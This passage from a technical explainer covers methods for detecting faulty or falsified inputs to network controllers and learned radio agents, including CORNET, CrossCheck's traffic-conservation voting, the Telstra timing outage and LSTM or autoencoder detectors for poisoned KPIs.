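Load varies with the time of day and the date, so an operator can compare each hour with the same hour and weekday in earlier weeks. Suppose a cell's load at 18:00 on the last five Mondays was 52%, 55%, 50%, 54% and 53%. The median is 53%, so a load of 54% this Monday is normal, even if the cell's average over the whole day is 30%. The median is safer than the mean because one unusual day, such as a festival, barely changes it. The operator can also compare a model's errors with the median error at the same hour and weekday.

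Comparing current data with earlier weeks fails when those weeks are a poor guide to the present. A new cell has no history, and its neighbours' history was recorded under the old layout. After the 2020 lockdown began, every earlier week was misleading.

Ericsson's *What causes increased dropped calls during summer* lists changes in foliage and road traffic as likely reasons dropped-call rates vary with the seasons. A five-week median lags about three weeks behind a seasonal trend, so a cell surrounded by trees would look slightly abnormal throughout the spring. Comparing with the same week of the previous year would remove the lag, but that requires a year of data, and the operator will have changed the network in the meantime.

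A fault can also become part of the baseline. Once a broken antenna has reduced the load on three of the last five Mondays, the median is a reduced load, and the alarm stops even though the antenna is still broken.

### Comparing a cell with similar cells

Weather and holidays affect many cells together, so an operator can check whether one cell has changed more than similar cells. *A Composition Framework for Change Management* (Mahimkar, Andrade and colleagues, 2021) describes how the US operator AT&T makes this comparison after upgrades. AT&T's tool, CORNET, monitors KPIs rather than learned models, but an operator could compare the models' errors in the same way.

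CORNET compares a study group of cells that received the change with a control group that did not. From data before the change, it estimates a factor β that links the two:

$$S=\beta C,$$

where S is the KPI in the study group and C the KPI in the control group. It then multiplies the control group's later values by β to predict the study group's, and tests whether the measured values differ. For example, if throughput was 40 megabits per second in the study group and 50 in the control group, β is 0.8. If rain then lowers the control group to 45, the prediction for the study group is 36. A measured value of 36 means the upgrade had no effect, while 30 points to a problem with the upgrade.

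The method needs unchanged cells for comparison. If a faulty software release reaches all similar cells on the same night, they all get worse together and the comparison shows no difference. AT&T reduces this risk by staging its software upgrades. Each begins with a trial on hundreds of nodes, and only about 10% of trials lead to a network-wide roll-out. The roll-out takes an average of 63 nightly maintenance windows for more than 60,000 nodes. Staging makes sense for retrained models too, because an operator that installs one at every cell at once has no unchanged cells to compare it with.

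Neighbouring cells can also be a bad control group, because a new cell takes traffic from them and interferes with their signals. CORNET can select the nearest neighbours with the same hardware, but these will have changed too. Cells further away avoid this problem, though they may have different weather.

Deciding which cells are similar is also hard. Iyer, Stoica and colleagues (2016), in *Fast and Accurate Performance Analysis of LTE Radio Access Networks*, found a base station in a very busy spot that served more than 300 devices, while another a mile away served 50. Models that pooled data from nearby stations were not much better at explaining dropped calls than one model for the whole network. Even cells in the same area can react differently to a change. In one case at AT&T, throughput rose on one carrier frequency and fell on two others on the same day, and a combined figure might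 not have shown either change.

### Matching alarms to change logs and event calendars

If an operator had seen the false interference alarms on the 5G testbed, a log entry for the new cell would have been the quickest way to explain them. Yu and colleagues used logs this way when they traced the failed throughput forecasts to control-rule updates.

On a large network, however, many matches are coincidences. According to Mahimkar and colleagues, the number of changes each day at AT&T equals 10% to 20% of the number of nodes. If the changes were spread evenly over the nodes, 24 to 48 of the 240 daily false alarms in the example would fall on a node that had changed the same day. Searching over three days would raise each alarm's chance of a coincidence to between 27% and 49%.

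The records may also be incomplete. *Detecting the Performance Impact of Upgrades in Large Operational Networks* (Mahimkar, Song and colleagues, 2010) studied router upgrades on an internet provider's network. Staff tracked upgrades by hand, the information was scattered across many teams, and upgrades often happened at different times than planned. The paper's tool, Mercury, therefore reconstructs the changes from daily copies of the routers' configurations and logs of the commands engineers typed. To reject coincidences, it links a change to a performance shift only if the same type of change coincides with a shift in the same direction at two or more locations. This rule removes many false matches but would also discard a real problem that affected only one router.

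An operator can use an event calendar to explain a crowd near a stadium, but not a spontaneous gathering or a match that ends late. A scheduled event also doesn't rule out a fault, because equipment is more likely to fail under heavy load. An operator that ignores every alarm during concerts would miss those failures.

Correctly matching a KPI change to a log entry does not show that the data are sound, because an ordinary upgrade can corrupt a KPI by changing what it measures. In the AT&T network, new software can introduce new codes for the causes of failed calls. If the KPI formula does not include them, those failures go uncounted and service appears to improve.

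### Persistence and grouping

An evening peak ends by itself, so an operator can wait to see whether a change lasts, for example by raising an alarm only after two abnormal checks in a row. If false alarms in successive hourly checks were independent, the chance of two in a row would be 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million. False alarms would then fall from 240 a day to 0.24, or about one every four days.

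In practice, abnormal hours tend to follow one another. If one false alarm in five repeats in the next hour, 48 false alarms a day remain. The table also includes a grouping rule, which divides the network into 500 groups of 20 neighbouring cells and raises an alarm only if at least two cells in a group are abnormal in the same hour. The table assumes that each check has a 90% chance of detecting a drifted model and that false alarms at different cells are independent.

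| Rule | False alarms per day | Real drifts detected per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One abnormal check | 240 | 1.8 | 0.7% |
| Two in a row, independent noise | 0.24 | 1.6 | 87% |
| Two in a row, one false alarm in five repeats | 48 | 1.6 | 3% |
| Two cells in a group, each drift affects all 20 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 47% |
| Two cells in a group, each drift affects one cell | 2.3 | 0.03 | 1.5% |

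The two-in-a-row figures count only drifts detected in their first two hours, and later checks would find most of the others. The grouping rule works well for regional problems but misses almost every drift at a single cell. A storm would also pass the rule because it disturbs neighbouring cells at the same time, but grouping would still save work because engineers would receive one report instead of 20.

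Mercury looks for lasting changes by replacing each value in a series with its rank and then accumulating the differences from the average rank. The largest of ten values gets rank 10 whether it is slightly larger than the rest or a hundred times larger, so a single spike has little influence. CORNET adjusts the waiting time to the size of the change, checking for massive failures within minutes and for small ones over several days.

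Waiting before raising an alarm doesn't help with planned upgrades, because the effects of a new cell persist. Waiting can also hide intermittent failures. On the 5G testbed, the throughput forecasts were wrong in short bursts, so a rule that required many bad intervals in a row might never have raised an alarm.

Another approach accumulates evidence over all checks. *OpenTwin* (2026) uses it for a digital twin, a simulator that runs alongside an Open RAN network and has to match its settings. A fixed threshold would produce more and more false alarms as the number of checks grew. The alternative is a running score. Let $z_r$ be the difference between twin and network at check r, scaled so that it normally varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and let δ be the size of shift to detect. In its simplest form, the score is

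$$E_t=\prod_{r=1}^{t}\exp\left(\delta z_r-\frac{\delta^2}{2}\right),$$

and the alarm sounds when it reaches 1/α. The full method averages several such scores with different values of δ. If the twin still fits the network, at most a share α of the periods between restarts ends in a false alarm, however often the software checks.

With δ = 1 and α = 1%, the alarm level is 100. A single difference of five standard deviations raises the score from 1 to 90, which is below the alarm level. A lasting difference of two standard deviations multiplies the score by about 4.5 at each check and triggers an alarm at the fourth. The score shrinks while the twin and the network agree, so after ten checks with no difference, the same shift takes seven checks to detect. The guarantee also assumes that differences in a healthy network behave as expected, which may not hold during a run of bad evenings.

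### How many models got worse at once

When each base station has its own model, the number of failing models also shows how widespread a problem is. Iyer and colleagues used this idea in CellScope, which they tested on ten months of data from a 4G network with more than two million subscribers. Its models explain dropped calls and low throughput rather than control the network. Each model has a part shared with similar stations and a small part that CellScope updates often.

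CellScope tests every new batch of data on the existing models and treats a significant drop in accuracy as an anomaly. A problem at one base station should affect one model, while a regional problem should affect many. Engineers can then update a failing model and compare it with the old version to look for the cause.

Models can also lose accuracy as their training data ages. When Iyer and colleagues trained models of dropped calls on one hour of data and applied them to the next, accuracy fell by 12%. If an operator stopped updating its models for an hour, many could get worse together even if the network was healthy. A bad update to the part the models share could have the same effect.

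CellScope can also filter out alarms with a known explanation. The operator's usual rule raised an alarm when more than 0.5% of connections dropped in ten minutes. CellScope instead predicts how many should drop, given the signal strength and interference at the time. If it predicts a probability p for each of n connections, it accepts any number of drops within

$$np\pm 2\sqrt{np(1-p)}.$$

With 2,000 connections and a predicted probability of 0.8%, the range is about 8 to 24 drops. Eighteen drops would exceed the 0.5% limit of ten but raise no alarm, while 30 would raise one. In a week of data from the 4G network, the usual rule would have raised many alarms that CellScope could explain. But callers are still cut off when the drops can be explained, and if the interference came from a badly configured neighbour, the filter would hide a fault that engineers could fix. Iyer and colleagues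 did not run CellScope on the live network, so its effect on engineers' work is unknown.

With more detailed records, an operator could also check what the failing cells have in common. A new cell should affect its own site and its neighbours, while a faulty release should affect the cells that run it, wherever they are. A broken data collector affects every cell that reports through it. If those cells are all in one region, the collector fault looks like a regional network problem, and the operator needs measurements that bypass the collector to tell the two apart.

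## Corrupted inputs to a traffic controller in a wide-area network

CrossCheck is a system that detects false inputs to a network controller, using measurements that bypass the usual collection software. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and a four-week trial on a wide-area network (WAN), which carries traffic between distant cities and data centres. The controller is a conventional optimiser, not a learned agent, and calculates the best routes for the inputs it receives. CrossCheck examines only those inputs, so the same check works for any system that uses them.

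Researchers have built learned agents for the same job. *ReWeave* (2025) uses a neural network to convert past tables of traffic demand directly into the share of traffic for each path. *LMTE* (2026) tests a language model in this role against two other learned controllers that also use past demand. A false demand table could do more lasting damage to such an agent than to a controller that reads only the latest table, which recovers as soon as a correct one arrives. An agent that reads a series of tables keeps using the false one until it drops out of the series or an engineer removes it.

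### Outages caused by false inputs

The controller needs two inputs, demand and topology. Demand is a table D in which the entry $D_{ij}$ is the rate of traffic that enters the network at router i and leaves at router j. Topology is a map of the working links and their capacities. In the network that Krentsel and colleagues studied, the servers that send the traffic run software that measures demand, while the map combines reports from routers with planning and maintenance records. Dozens of services process these data before the controller receives them, and a bug in any service can make the inputs wrong.

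Krentsel and colleagues read the post-mortem reports for all major outages in one large cloud network from 2019 to 2024. Incorrect inputs were the most common root cause and accounted for more than a third of the outages, but the researchers do not give the number of outages. In a conference talk, they name Google's WAN as the site of their trial, and five of the seven are affiliated with Google. An earlier study of more than 100 outages at Google did not report incorrect inputs as the leading cause. That study was nearly a decade older and also covered networks without a central controller, so the share could be different for a telecom operator whose routers work out routes among themselves.

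In one outage, about a third of the network's capacity was missing from the controller's map. Engineers had updated some of the programs that combine link data from the routers into regional maps. The update contained a timing bug, so these programs sometimes finished a map before receiving data from all the routers. Another program then joined the incomplete maps into a global one. The controller fitted as much traffic as it could into the capacity on the map and held back the rest, which caused congestion even though the missing links were working.

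Suppose three links of 100 gigabits per second each connect two cities, and the traffic between them is 250 gigabits per second. If one link disappears from the controller's map, the controller plans for a capacity of 200 and holds back 50 while the third link is idle.

Krentsel and colleagues cite a Google Cloud incident report from February 2023 for this outage. IsDown's *Multiple services are being impacted globally within Google Cloud* (2023), a copy of the public notice, dates the disruption to 27 February and gives its length as about an hour.

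The controller's static checks, which apply fixed rules to each input, rejected any map that was empty or had an empty region. The false map passed because every region still had some capacity. In another outage, a check looked for metropolitan areas that had lost all their routers, but the faulty map had lost many routers in many areas without losing all of them in any one area. Operators tend to add such rules after each incident, so the rules are better at catching repeats of past failures than new kinds of failure.

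Other outages began with incorrect demand measurements or router reports. A new release of the measurement software on the servers counted only part of the demand, so the controller chose routes with too little capacity for the real traffic. A bug in one router operating system caused it to send some telemetry messages twice, and one of the two copies, at random, reported that no packets had arrived. Control software then classified healthy connections as faulty and removed them from the map.

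### Counting the same traffic several times

CrossCheck looks for contradictions between the controller's inputs and the routers' own counters. Traffic that leaves one end of a link should arrive at the other, and traffic into a router should equal traffic out. For a link l from router X to router Y, let $l_{out}^X$ be the rate that X counts as sent and $l_{in}^Y$ the rate that Y counts as received. Three relations should then hold:

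$$l_{out}^X=l_{in}^Y,\qquad \sum_{\text{links at }X} l_{in}^X=\sum_{\text{links at }X} l_{out}^X,\qquad l_{demand}=l_{out}^X=l_{in}^Y.$$

The last relation connects the counters to the demand table. CrossCheck reads the routers' forwarding entries, which determine the path of each flow, and adds up all the demands that should cross a link to get $l_{demand}$. If the table lists 30 units from one city and 50 from another, and both flows use the link, then $l_{demand}$ is 80 and the two counters should read 80.

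These relations hold only approximately on a live network because clocks differ slightly, packets are in transit when a counter is read, and routes can change during a measurement. Krentsel and colleagues measured the mismatches on the trial network in five-minute windows over two weeks.

| Comparison | Mismatch in normal operation |
|---|---|
| Link status at the two ends | Disagreement in 0.02% of reports |
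| Traffic sent and received on a link | Under 4% on 95% of links |
| Traffic into and out of a router | Up to 0.21% at 95% of routers |
| Load expected from demand and load on the counters | Up to 5.6% on 75% of links, and up to 15.3% on 95% |

A test for exact equality would be useless. *Invariant Discovery for Networked Systems* (2026), which searches production data for such relations automatically, found that the two ends of a link agreed exactly in barely a sixth of snapshots. It also found a consistent offset between incoming and outgoing traffic at every router. When CrossCheck repairs counters, it therefore treats two loads within 5% of each other as equal.

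On the trial network, CrossCheck also needed two corrections that the laboratory version lacked. Loads calculated from demand were consistently 2% below the counter readings, because some routers counted packet headers and the demand software did not. Some traffic also left a data centre and returned to it without crossing the WAN, so it appeared on the counters but not in the demand table. An operator installing CrossCheck on another network would have to look for similar differences.

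### Repair by voting

When a counter contradicts the demand table, either could be wrong, so CrossCheck repairs the counters before it checks the table. For each link, it collects several estimates of the load and uses the value with the most support.

Suppose router X receives 100, 40 and 60 units on three links and sends 50 and 70 units on two others. The remaining link, from X to Y, must carry

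$$(100+40+60)-(50+70)=80.$$

The same calculation at router Y gives a second estimate. CrossCheck then has five votes on the link's load: the two estimates, the readings from the link's two counters, and the load expected from demand. The next table shows what the votes would be if both counters failed and read zero.

| Source of the estimate | Load | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Counter at X | 0 | 1 |
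| Counter at Y | 0 | 1 |
| Demand table | 80 | 1 |
| Balance of traffic at X | 80 | 1 |
| Balance of traffic at Y | 80 | 1 |

The value 80 wins by three votes to two, even though the two counters agree. Krentsel and colleagues prove that CrossCheck always repairs faults confined to a single link if the demand table and paths are correct and the remaining noise is within the tolerance.

The balance at X depends on the accuracy of the readings on the other five links. Each of these links has three direct estimates (two counters and the demand table), which makes $3^5=243$ possible combinations. CrossCheck samples these combinations in 20 rounds, picking one estimate per link at random in each round and calculating the balance. The resulting vote is weighted by the share of rounds that support the most common answer.

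If X's counter on the 40-unit link also reads zero, about a third of the rounds use that zero and arrive at 40 instead of 80. X's vote then has a weight of about 0.67, so the total for 80 falls from 3 to about 2.67, still more than the 2 for zero. CrossCheck next finalizes the load of the link with the strongest support and repeats the procedure for the others. Once it has finalized the correct load for the 40-unit link, every round uses that value and X's vote regains its full weight.

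The procedure counts the demand table as a vote, even though the purpose is to test that table. The table doesn't depend on the router counters, so it can break a tie when several of them fail. Krentsel and colleagues tested this on data from GÉANT, a European research network with 22 routers, after corrupting 30% of the counters. Without repair, more than 90% of checks on correct demand tables raised a false alarm. A single round of voting without the demand table reduced this rate only slightly. Adding the table's vote brought the largest improvement, and the full procedure reduced the rate to below 2%.

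A false demand table could outvote the correct counters on some links, and its errors would go unnoticed. In simulations that removed 10% of demand, CrossCheck still detected every false table at every level of counter damage tested.

Voting can still identify the wrong source as faulty if one bug affects all the counters. Suppose a software release makes every router report half its true traffic. Both ends of each link still agree, and traffic into each router still equals traffic out, so there are four votes for 40 and only the demand table gives 80. CrossCheck would raise an alarm but reject a correct table. Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Case for Validating Inputs in Software-Defined WANs* that operators limit such bugs by buying routers from several vendors and installing new software in stages.

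That paper proposed a simpler repair. When the readings from the two ends of a link differed by more than about 2%, the method discarded both and calculated the load from the balance at a neighbouring router. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) used language models to write and improve repair programs over 300 rounds. The best program had a repair score of 95%, compared with 86% for the 2024 method. The comparison did not include CrossCheck's voting.

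### Separating a broken router from a false demand table

After the repair, CrossCheck compares each link's repaired load with the load expected from demand. It accepts the demand table if

$$\frac{\text{number of links with a difference of at most }\tau}{\text{number of all links}}>\Gamma.$$

Both thresholds come from a calibration period in which operators believe the inputs are correct. On the trial network, this period lasted two weeks. Krentsel and colleagues set τ to 5.588%, the 75th percentile of the differences. They set Γ to 71.4%, just below the lowest share of matching links in any calibration interval. In a network with 1,000 links, about 750 would normally match, and the alarm would sound if 714 or fewer did.

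A faulty router usually disturbs only its own links. A router with five neighbours has ten one-way links. Even if the repair failed on all of them, the number of matching links would fall only from 750 to 740, which is not enough to trigger an alarm.

A false demand table causes mismatches throughout the network because each demand crosses many routers. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a network with 150 routers, 100 of them at the border, which produces 10,000 demand entries. If each demand uses four paths with five routers on each, it affects about 40 counter readings. If 5% of the entries are wrong, those 500 entries create 20,000 discrepancies, an average of more than 13 for each of 1,500 counters.

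The rule detects errors that affect much of the network, but it can miss a single wrong entry, such as one that omits all the traffic between two cities. If that traffic uses four paths with five routers each, the paths have 16 links in total. Even if all 16 stopped matching, a network with 1,000 links would still have about 734 matching links, and the rule would raise no alarm. An operator that cares about one critical route therefore needs a separate check for it.

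A fault during calibration can set Γ too low, so that similar faults later count as normal, as can also happen with seasonal baselines. An operator should therefore investigate the worst intervals before using them to set the threshold.

CrossCheck tests the map by taking a majority vote among five signals for each link: whether each end reports a working physical connection, whether each end receives regular test messages from the other, and whether the repaired load is above zero. In the outage with the missing capacity, the links absent from the map were working, so signals from their routers could have shown that the map was wrong. Krentsel and colleagues report that this vote identified every incorrect map in their outage records.

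### Four weeks on a live network

Krentsel and colleagues tested CrossCheck in a shadow run on a network with about 100 routers and 1,000 one-way links. CrossCheck read live data for four weeks but did not send its results to the controller. Each check took less than ten seconds, which is fast enough for a controller that revises its decisions every few minutes.

CrossCheck raised no false alarms and detected the one incorrect input known to have occurred. A bug in a new software release caused one copy of the demand database to count demand from the servers twice, which doubled all demands in that copy for most of three days, until staff found the bug and rolled back the release. The share of matching links fell steeply during that time. The existing static checks had missed the error.

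The bug caused no outage because the controller used a different copy of the database, but it affected systems that plan future capacity. The researchers note that similar bugs had caused some of the outages in their study.

This incident is good evidence that the method works outside a simulation, on a fault nobody had planted. It can't establish a detection rate, because one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 5%. Doubled demand is also easy to detect because it puts every busy link far outside the tolerance. Comparing total demand with the total traffic entering the network would have exposed it too. Smaller errors may have gone unnoticed by both CrossCheck and the staff, so nobody would have counted them as misses.

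The lack of false alarms is also inconclusive, because zero in about 25 healthy days is compatible with a true rate of up to one every eight days. The threshold was set just below the lowest score from two weeks of calibration. If healthy scores behave the same way throughout, there is about a one-in-three chance that the lowest score across calibration and the trial would fall in those two weeks, so the result could partly be luck. A trial of several months that included major upgrades and cable cuts would give a much better estimate of how often staff would have to respond.

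The trial also did not test how to respond when an input is rejected. Krentsel and colleagues (2024) suggest alerting an engineer or temporarily returning to the last accepted input. An old map of the network is a reasonable substitute for a few minutes, but it is dangerous if a cable fails in the meantime and the controller keeps sending traffic towards that cable.

### Simulated faults

For larger samples, Krentsel and colleagues added faults by computer to 2,000 snapshots from the trial network. They also used 4,000 snapshots each from GÉANT and Abilene, a US research network with 12 routers. The table gives results for the trial network, except for the test with zeroed counters, which also included GÉANT and Abilene.

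| Simulated fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Removal of 2–3% of total demand | 74% detected |
| Removal of 5% or more of total demand | All detected |
| Random increases and decreases in demand, as in an outdated table | Slightly fewer detected than with removals |
| Random counters set to zero | No false alarms with up to 30% of counters affected |
| Counters zeroed or scaled, at random or for whole routers | No false alarms with up to 25% of counters affected |
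| Routers report no forwarding entries | False alarms begin when more than 4% of routers are affected |

The detection results are for errors spread over at least 5% of the table's entries, so they do not contradict the finding that a single false entry can go undetected.

CrossCheck tolerates zeroed values in 30% of counters but missing forwarding entries in only 4% of routers. It tolerates more false counters because each affects one link and can be corrected using neighbouring counters. When a router's forwarding entries are missing, CrossCheck cannot follow flows beyond that router, so the expected load is wrong on all later links. A fault in a few routers then looks like a false demand table. Krentsel and colleagues argue that such failures usually affect one router and are easy to recognise, and they recommend skipping the demand check when one occurs.

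The method works better in large networks. In Abilene, an increase in one demand often cancels a decrease in another because the two flows share the same few links. CrossCheck detected nearly 90% of the altered tables there when the changes amounted to 10% of demand. More links also make the share of matching links steadier. If each of n links matches independently with probability p, the false alarm rate is at most

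$$e^{-nD},\qquad D=\Gamma\ln\frac{\Gamma}{p}+(1-\Gamma)\ln\frac{1-\Gamma}{1-p}.$$

With p = 0.75 and Γ = 0.6, this limit is about 5.4% for Abilene's 54 one-way links, 0.19% for GÉANT's 116, and practically zero for a network with 1,000.

The simulations began with independent random noise on each link and adjusted it to match the distributions measured on the live network. This reproduces the typical size of the mismatches, but not necessarily the way they cluster after a cable cut. Real links are not independent, since a route change can disturb every link along two paths at once, and a congested router can delay readings from all its neighbours.

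### Unusual inputs and false inputs

Checks against history compare an input with earlier ones, as the seasonal baselines for radio cells do, so they can reject an input that is correct but unusual. If an earthquake disables a third of the routers, the correct map will resemble the false map that lost a third of its capacity. A limit strict enough to reject the false map would also reject the correct one, and the controller might then send traffic into the damaged area. CrossCheck can tell the two cases apart because, after an earthquake, the counters and status reports would confirm that the missing links are down.

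The table compares the two approaches, assuming that the routers' counters are mostly correct and that the historical check has a fairly strict limit.

| Input | Check against history | CrossCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Correct map after a disaster | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| Correct demand during a sudden surge | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| Doubled demand | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Demand table from the same hour last week | Accepts it | Rejects it if demand has changed enough |
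| Table with the destinations of two equal flows exchanged | Accepts it if both flows look normal | Can accept it |

CrossCheck's comparison of demand data with router counters helps engineers diagnose problems in an agent that models normal traffic. If the agent's forecast errors double overnight and the two sources disagree, the data are probably corrupted. If the sources agree, the traffic itself has probably changed, though engineers can't tell from CrossCheck whether the change is temporary.

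The last row of the table describes false data that satisfy every conservation check. Suppose router A sends 100 units to D, B sends 100 to E, and both flows share a link in the middle of the network. A bug then swaps the destinations, so the demand table lists A to E and B to D. Every link still has the same expected load as before, either 100 or 200, and all the counters agree. The error would go undetected until the controller moved the wrong flow.

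To solve this, the operator would need data that record where individual flows begin and end. More counters of the same kind would not be enough. A network with 100 border routers has 10,000 demand entries, but the totals entering and leaving at each router provide only 200 equations. Counters inside the network add more equations, but many different demand tables can still produce the same loads.

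Software can also learn which measurements normally agree, so engineers don't have to write the relations by hand. Krentsel and colleagues (2024) warn that some learned relations hold only by chance. If all the routers at one site are out of use throughout the training period, their traffic counters will read the same, and the software may infer that they must always be equal. It would then raise a false alarm as soon as the site returned to service. Traffic conservation is safer because it follows from how networks carry data.

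### Radio and service data without a second measurement

Conservation checks need at least two measurements of the same traffic, which are not always available even in a WAN. A link that leaves the operator's network has a counter only at the operator's end, so CrossCheck has three estimates of the link's load instead of five. The radio link to a phone has a similar problem because the customer owns the device at the other end.

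Data volume is probably the easiest radio measurement to check. Traffic to phones connected to a site crosses the link between the site and the core network, so the volumes reported by the site's cells should add up to roughly the traffic on that link. Engineers would have to correct for packet headers and data sent more than once over the air. The comparison would expose a counter that reports half the true volume, but not traffic credited to the wrong cell at the same site.

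Other inputs to radio agents have weaker support:

| Data | Possible comparison | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Phones moving between cells | Departures from one cell and arrivals at its neighbours | Phones that switch off or lose their connection during the move |
| Share of radio capacity in use | Data volume and signal quality in the same cell | Moderate errors, because the same volume needs more capacity when signals are weak |
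| Signal strength at a phone | Reports from nearby phones | Errors smaller than the normal difference between positions and devices |
| Dropped calls | Session records in the core network | A wrong cause, if both systems use the same classification |
| Position of a phone | Another positioning method | Errors where that method also works badly |

Signal strength readings cannot be checked against a conservation rule, as traffic counts can. Most of the power a base station transmits never reaches a phone, and two phones a few metres apart can receive very different amounts. An operator can reject an impossible reading, but someone who deliberately falsifies readings can keep them within the plausible range.

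Records of what operators intend are also hard to confirm. Operators mark a router as "drained" when the controller should avoid it. Measurements can reveal a failed router that nobody has marked. But when a marked router can still carry traffic, the mark may be an error or preparation for maintenance. Krentsel and colleagues suggest recording a reason with each mark and requiring both ends of a link to announce the mark. The same ambiguity affects energy-saving agents, because a cell with no traffic could be asleep on purpose, broken or missing from the telemetry.

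A failure at the Australian operator Telstra, which involved no learned agent, shows what can happen when systems accept an input without checking it against another source. The outage on 8 July 2026 affected 8.8 million people, according to Hackaday's *Australia’s Nationwide Phone Outage Was An Embarrassing Failure* (2026). A report published by Telstra traces it to planned work on a time server, which returned to service and began sending a date from 2006 into the mobile core network.

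Telstra had time servers in Melbourne, Sydney and Perth. TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* explains that the systems that received the false date from Melbourne still accepted it as valid. UTS's *A timing glitch was behind Telstra’s nationwide outage* (2026) points out that one server in such a timing hierarchy can give the wrong time to all those below it. Comparing the dates from the three cities before using any of them would probably have revealed the error.

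Having several time servers did not guarantee independent measurements either. iTnews' *Telstra sowed seeds for its July mobile outage in 2020* reports that earlier equipment changes had left Melbourne and Sydney relying on each other for the time, while only Perth kept its redundant sources. An operator that checks one measurement against another therefore has to confirm, after each equipment change, that the two still come from separate sources.

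## Falsified measurements sent to a radio controller

A radio controller often has only one report of a phone's throughput or signal strength, so it can't reject a false value by comparing it with other reports of the same quantity, as CrossCheck can. If someone falsifies that report, the remaining evidence is indirect, such as the phone's earlier reports or the load on nearby cells. Researchers have built several detectors that use such evidence to protect the xApps that control base stations.

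### How false reports cause bad decisions

A traffic-steering xApp decides which cell should serve each phone. In one common design, it forecasts the service the phone would get from each nearby cell and picks the best. If a congested cell reports high throughput, the xApp may move phones there and slow their connections.

False reports can also mislead an xApp that allocates capacity. *KPI Poisoning* (Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2024) describes an xApp that assigns a phone more resource blocks (units of frequency and time) when its throughput is below target. Suppose each block carries 1 megabit per second and a phone is getting its target of 20. A false report of 15 would make the xApp add five blocks that the phone doesn't need, which might leave too few for other phones. The researchers reviewed six uses of xApps and judged false reports most harmful in traffic steering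 and in energy saving, where switching off the wrong cells can leave an area without coverage.

In *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN*, Groen, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tested a reinforcement-learning agent that divides capacity among three types of service and chooses how to schedule phones. When they added random noise to its KPIs, more than 95% of its actions differed from those it took on the true data. This figure measures the agent's sensitivity to false data rather than the harm to service, since a different action is not always a worse one. Passing the KPIs through an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, smoothed out some of the noise and made the agent's capacity decisions deviate far less. But smoothing does not alert engineers that the reports are false.

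Falsified data may come from a business partner. When operators share a network, one may earn money by serving another's customers, which gives it a reason to make its cells look better than they are. Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Rogue Cell* with six cells and 50 phones. A cell that sent false reports received 248.5% more phones than it would have otherwise.

Encryption and authentication can stop an outsider from altering reports on the E2 link between a base station and the controller. Groen and colleagues found that encryption added at most 0.05 milliseconds of processing delay. Reports from ten phones took up 3.5 megabits per second, while the fastest encryption method they tested could handle 1,370. Encryption cannot help if the attacker controls the base-station unit that produces the reports, because the unit will encrypt the false values too. Operators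 therefore also need a way to check the reported values.

### From a prediction to an alarm

One way to check a report is to predict it. An LSTM, a neural network for sequences, trains on a long record of healthy reports. During operation, it takes the latest few reports and predicts the next one. *LSTM-Based Anomaly Detection* (2019) defines the prediction error at time t as the absolute difference between the report $x_t$ and the prediction $\hat{x}_t$:

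$$e_t=\left|x_t-\hat{x}_t\right|.$$

The software raises an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold, which engineers set using the errors on healthy data. Suppose a phone's throughput has been close to 20 megabits per second and the model predicts 20 for the next second. On healthy data, the errors average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the engineers set the threshold four standard deviations above the average, at 3. A report of 24 would raise an alarm, but a report of 22 would not.

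The false report then becomes part of the history for the next prediction. After several reports of 24, the model may predict 24 and the alarm may stop, even though the reports are still false. When true reports return, the error jumps again. The software can avoid this by replacing a suspicious report in the history with the model's prediction, but a real, lasting change would then keep the alarm on until an engineer intervened.

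The controller's own commands also affect the next report. If an xApp has just given a phone more capacity, the phone's throughput should rise. *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (2018) describes a detector whose model takes as input both a spacecraft's telemetry and the commands sent to it. A detector for radio reports that doesn't receive the xApps' commands could mistake the result of a command for a false report.

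Open RAN measurements are regular enough for short-term forecasts. *FALCON* (2025) uses an LSTM to forecast KPIs and predict equipment faults up to five seconds ahead, with an average accuracy of 98.73%. The paper did not test falsified reports, which an attacker may have designed to look normal.

Aizikovich and colleagues compare each report with a reconstruction instead of a forecast. Their detector, MARRS, uses 11 measurements for each cell, including throughput, signal strength and the number of phones arriving and leaving. One autoencoder per cell compresses these measurements. A second network reconstructs the original measurements from the cell's compressed version and the average of the compressed versions from all other cells. Both networks train only on healthy data, so a large difference between the reconstruction and the report suggests that the report is false.

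In simulation, MARRS classified 99.2% of samples correctly, with an F1 score of 0.978. If both figures come from the same test set, about 18% of the samples were false, the detection rate was at least 95% and the false alarm rate was at most about 1%. An extended version raises an alarm only if most of the time windows in a sequence look false. If each of five windows had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the false alarm rate would fall to about 0.001%, but an alarm would come only after at least three suspicious windows.

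### Training a detector on examples of false reports

Alimohammadi and colleagues also use an LSTM in *KPI Poisoning*, but theirs classifies each new sequence of reports as true or false instead of predicting the next report. It trains on labelled examples of both. Such a classifier can learn subtle signs of the falsifications in its training data, but it may miss other kinds. A predictor needs no examples of false reports, but it reacts to anything unusual.

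The data came from a commercial Open RAN emulator with three base stations and 50 phones. For three hours, the emulator recorded six KPIs per phone every second: throughput, resource blocks and packets per second, each for uploads and downloads. The researchers then replaced the true values with false ones for randomly chosen phones and periods. To generate the false values, they calculated the mean and covariance of each chosen phone's KPIs, multiplied both by a factor between 1.2 and 1.5, and sampled from the resulting distribution.

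Throughput inflated by a factor of 1.2 is hard to notice in a single report. If a phone's throughput averages 10 megabits per second with a standard deviation of 2, the false values average 12, one standard deviation higher. If throughput follows a normal distribution, about 16% of true reports exceed 12. But the average of ten independent reports has a standard deviation of 0.63, so an average of 12 would be more than three standard deviations too high. In the experiment, detection improved with longer sequences and larger falsifications, and the detection rate ranged from 62% to 99%. Longer sequences also produced fewer false alarms. Each check took 40 to 50 milliseconds.

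The experiment did not compare the LSTM with a baseline, so it cannot show what the LSTM adds. The calculation above suggests that a simple rule, such as an alarm on a high ten-second average, might detect many of the same falsifications.

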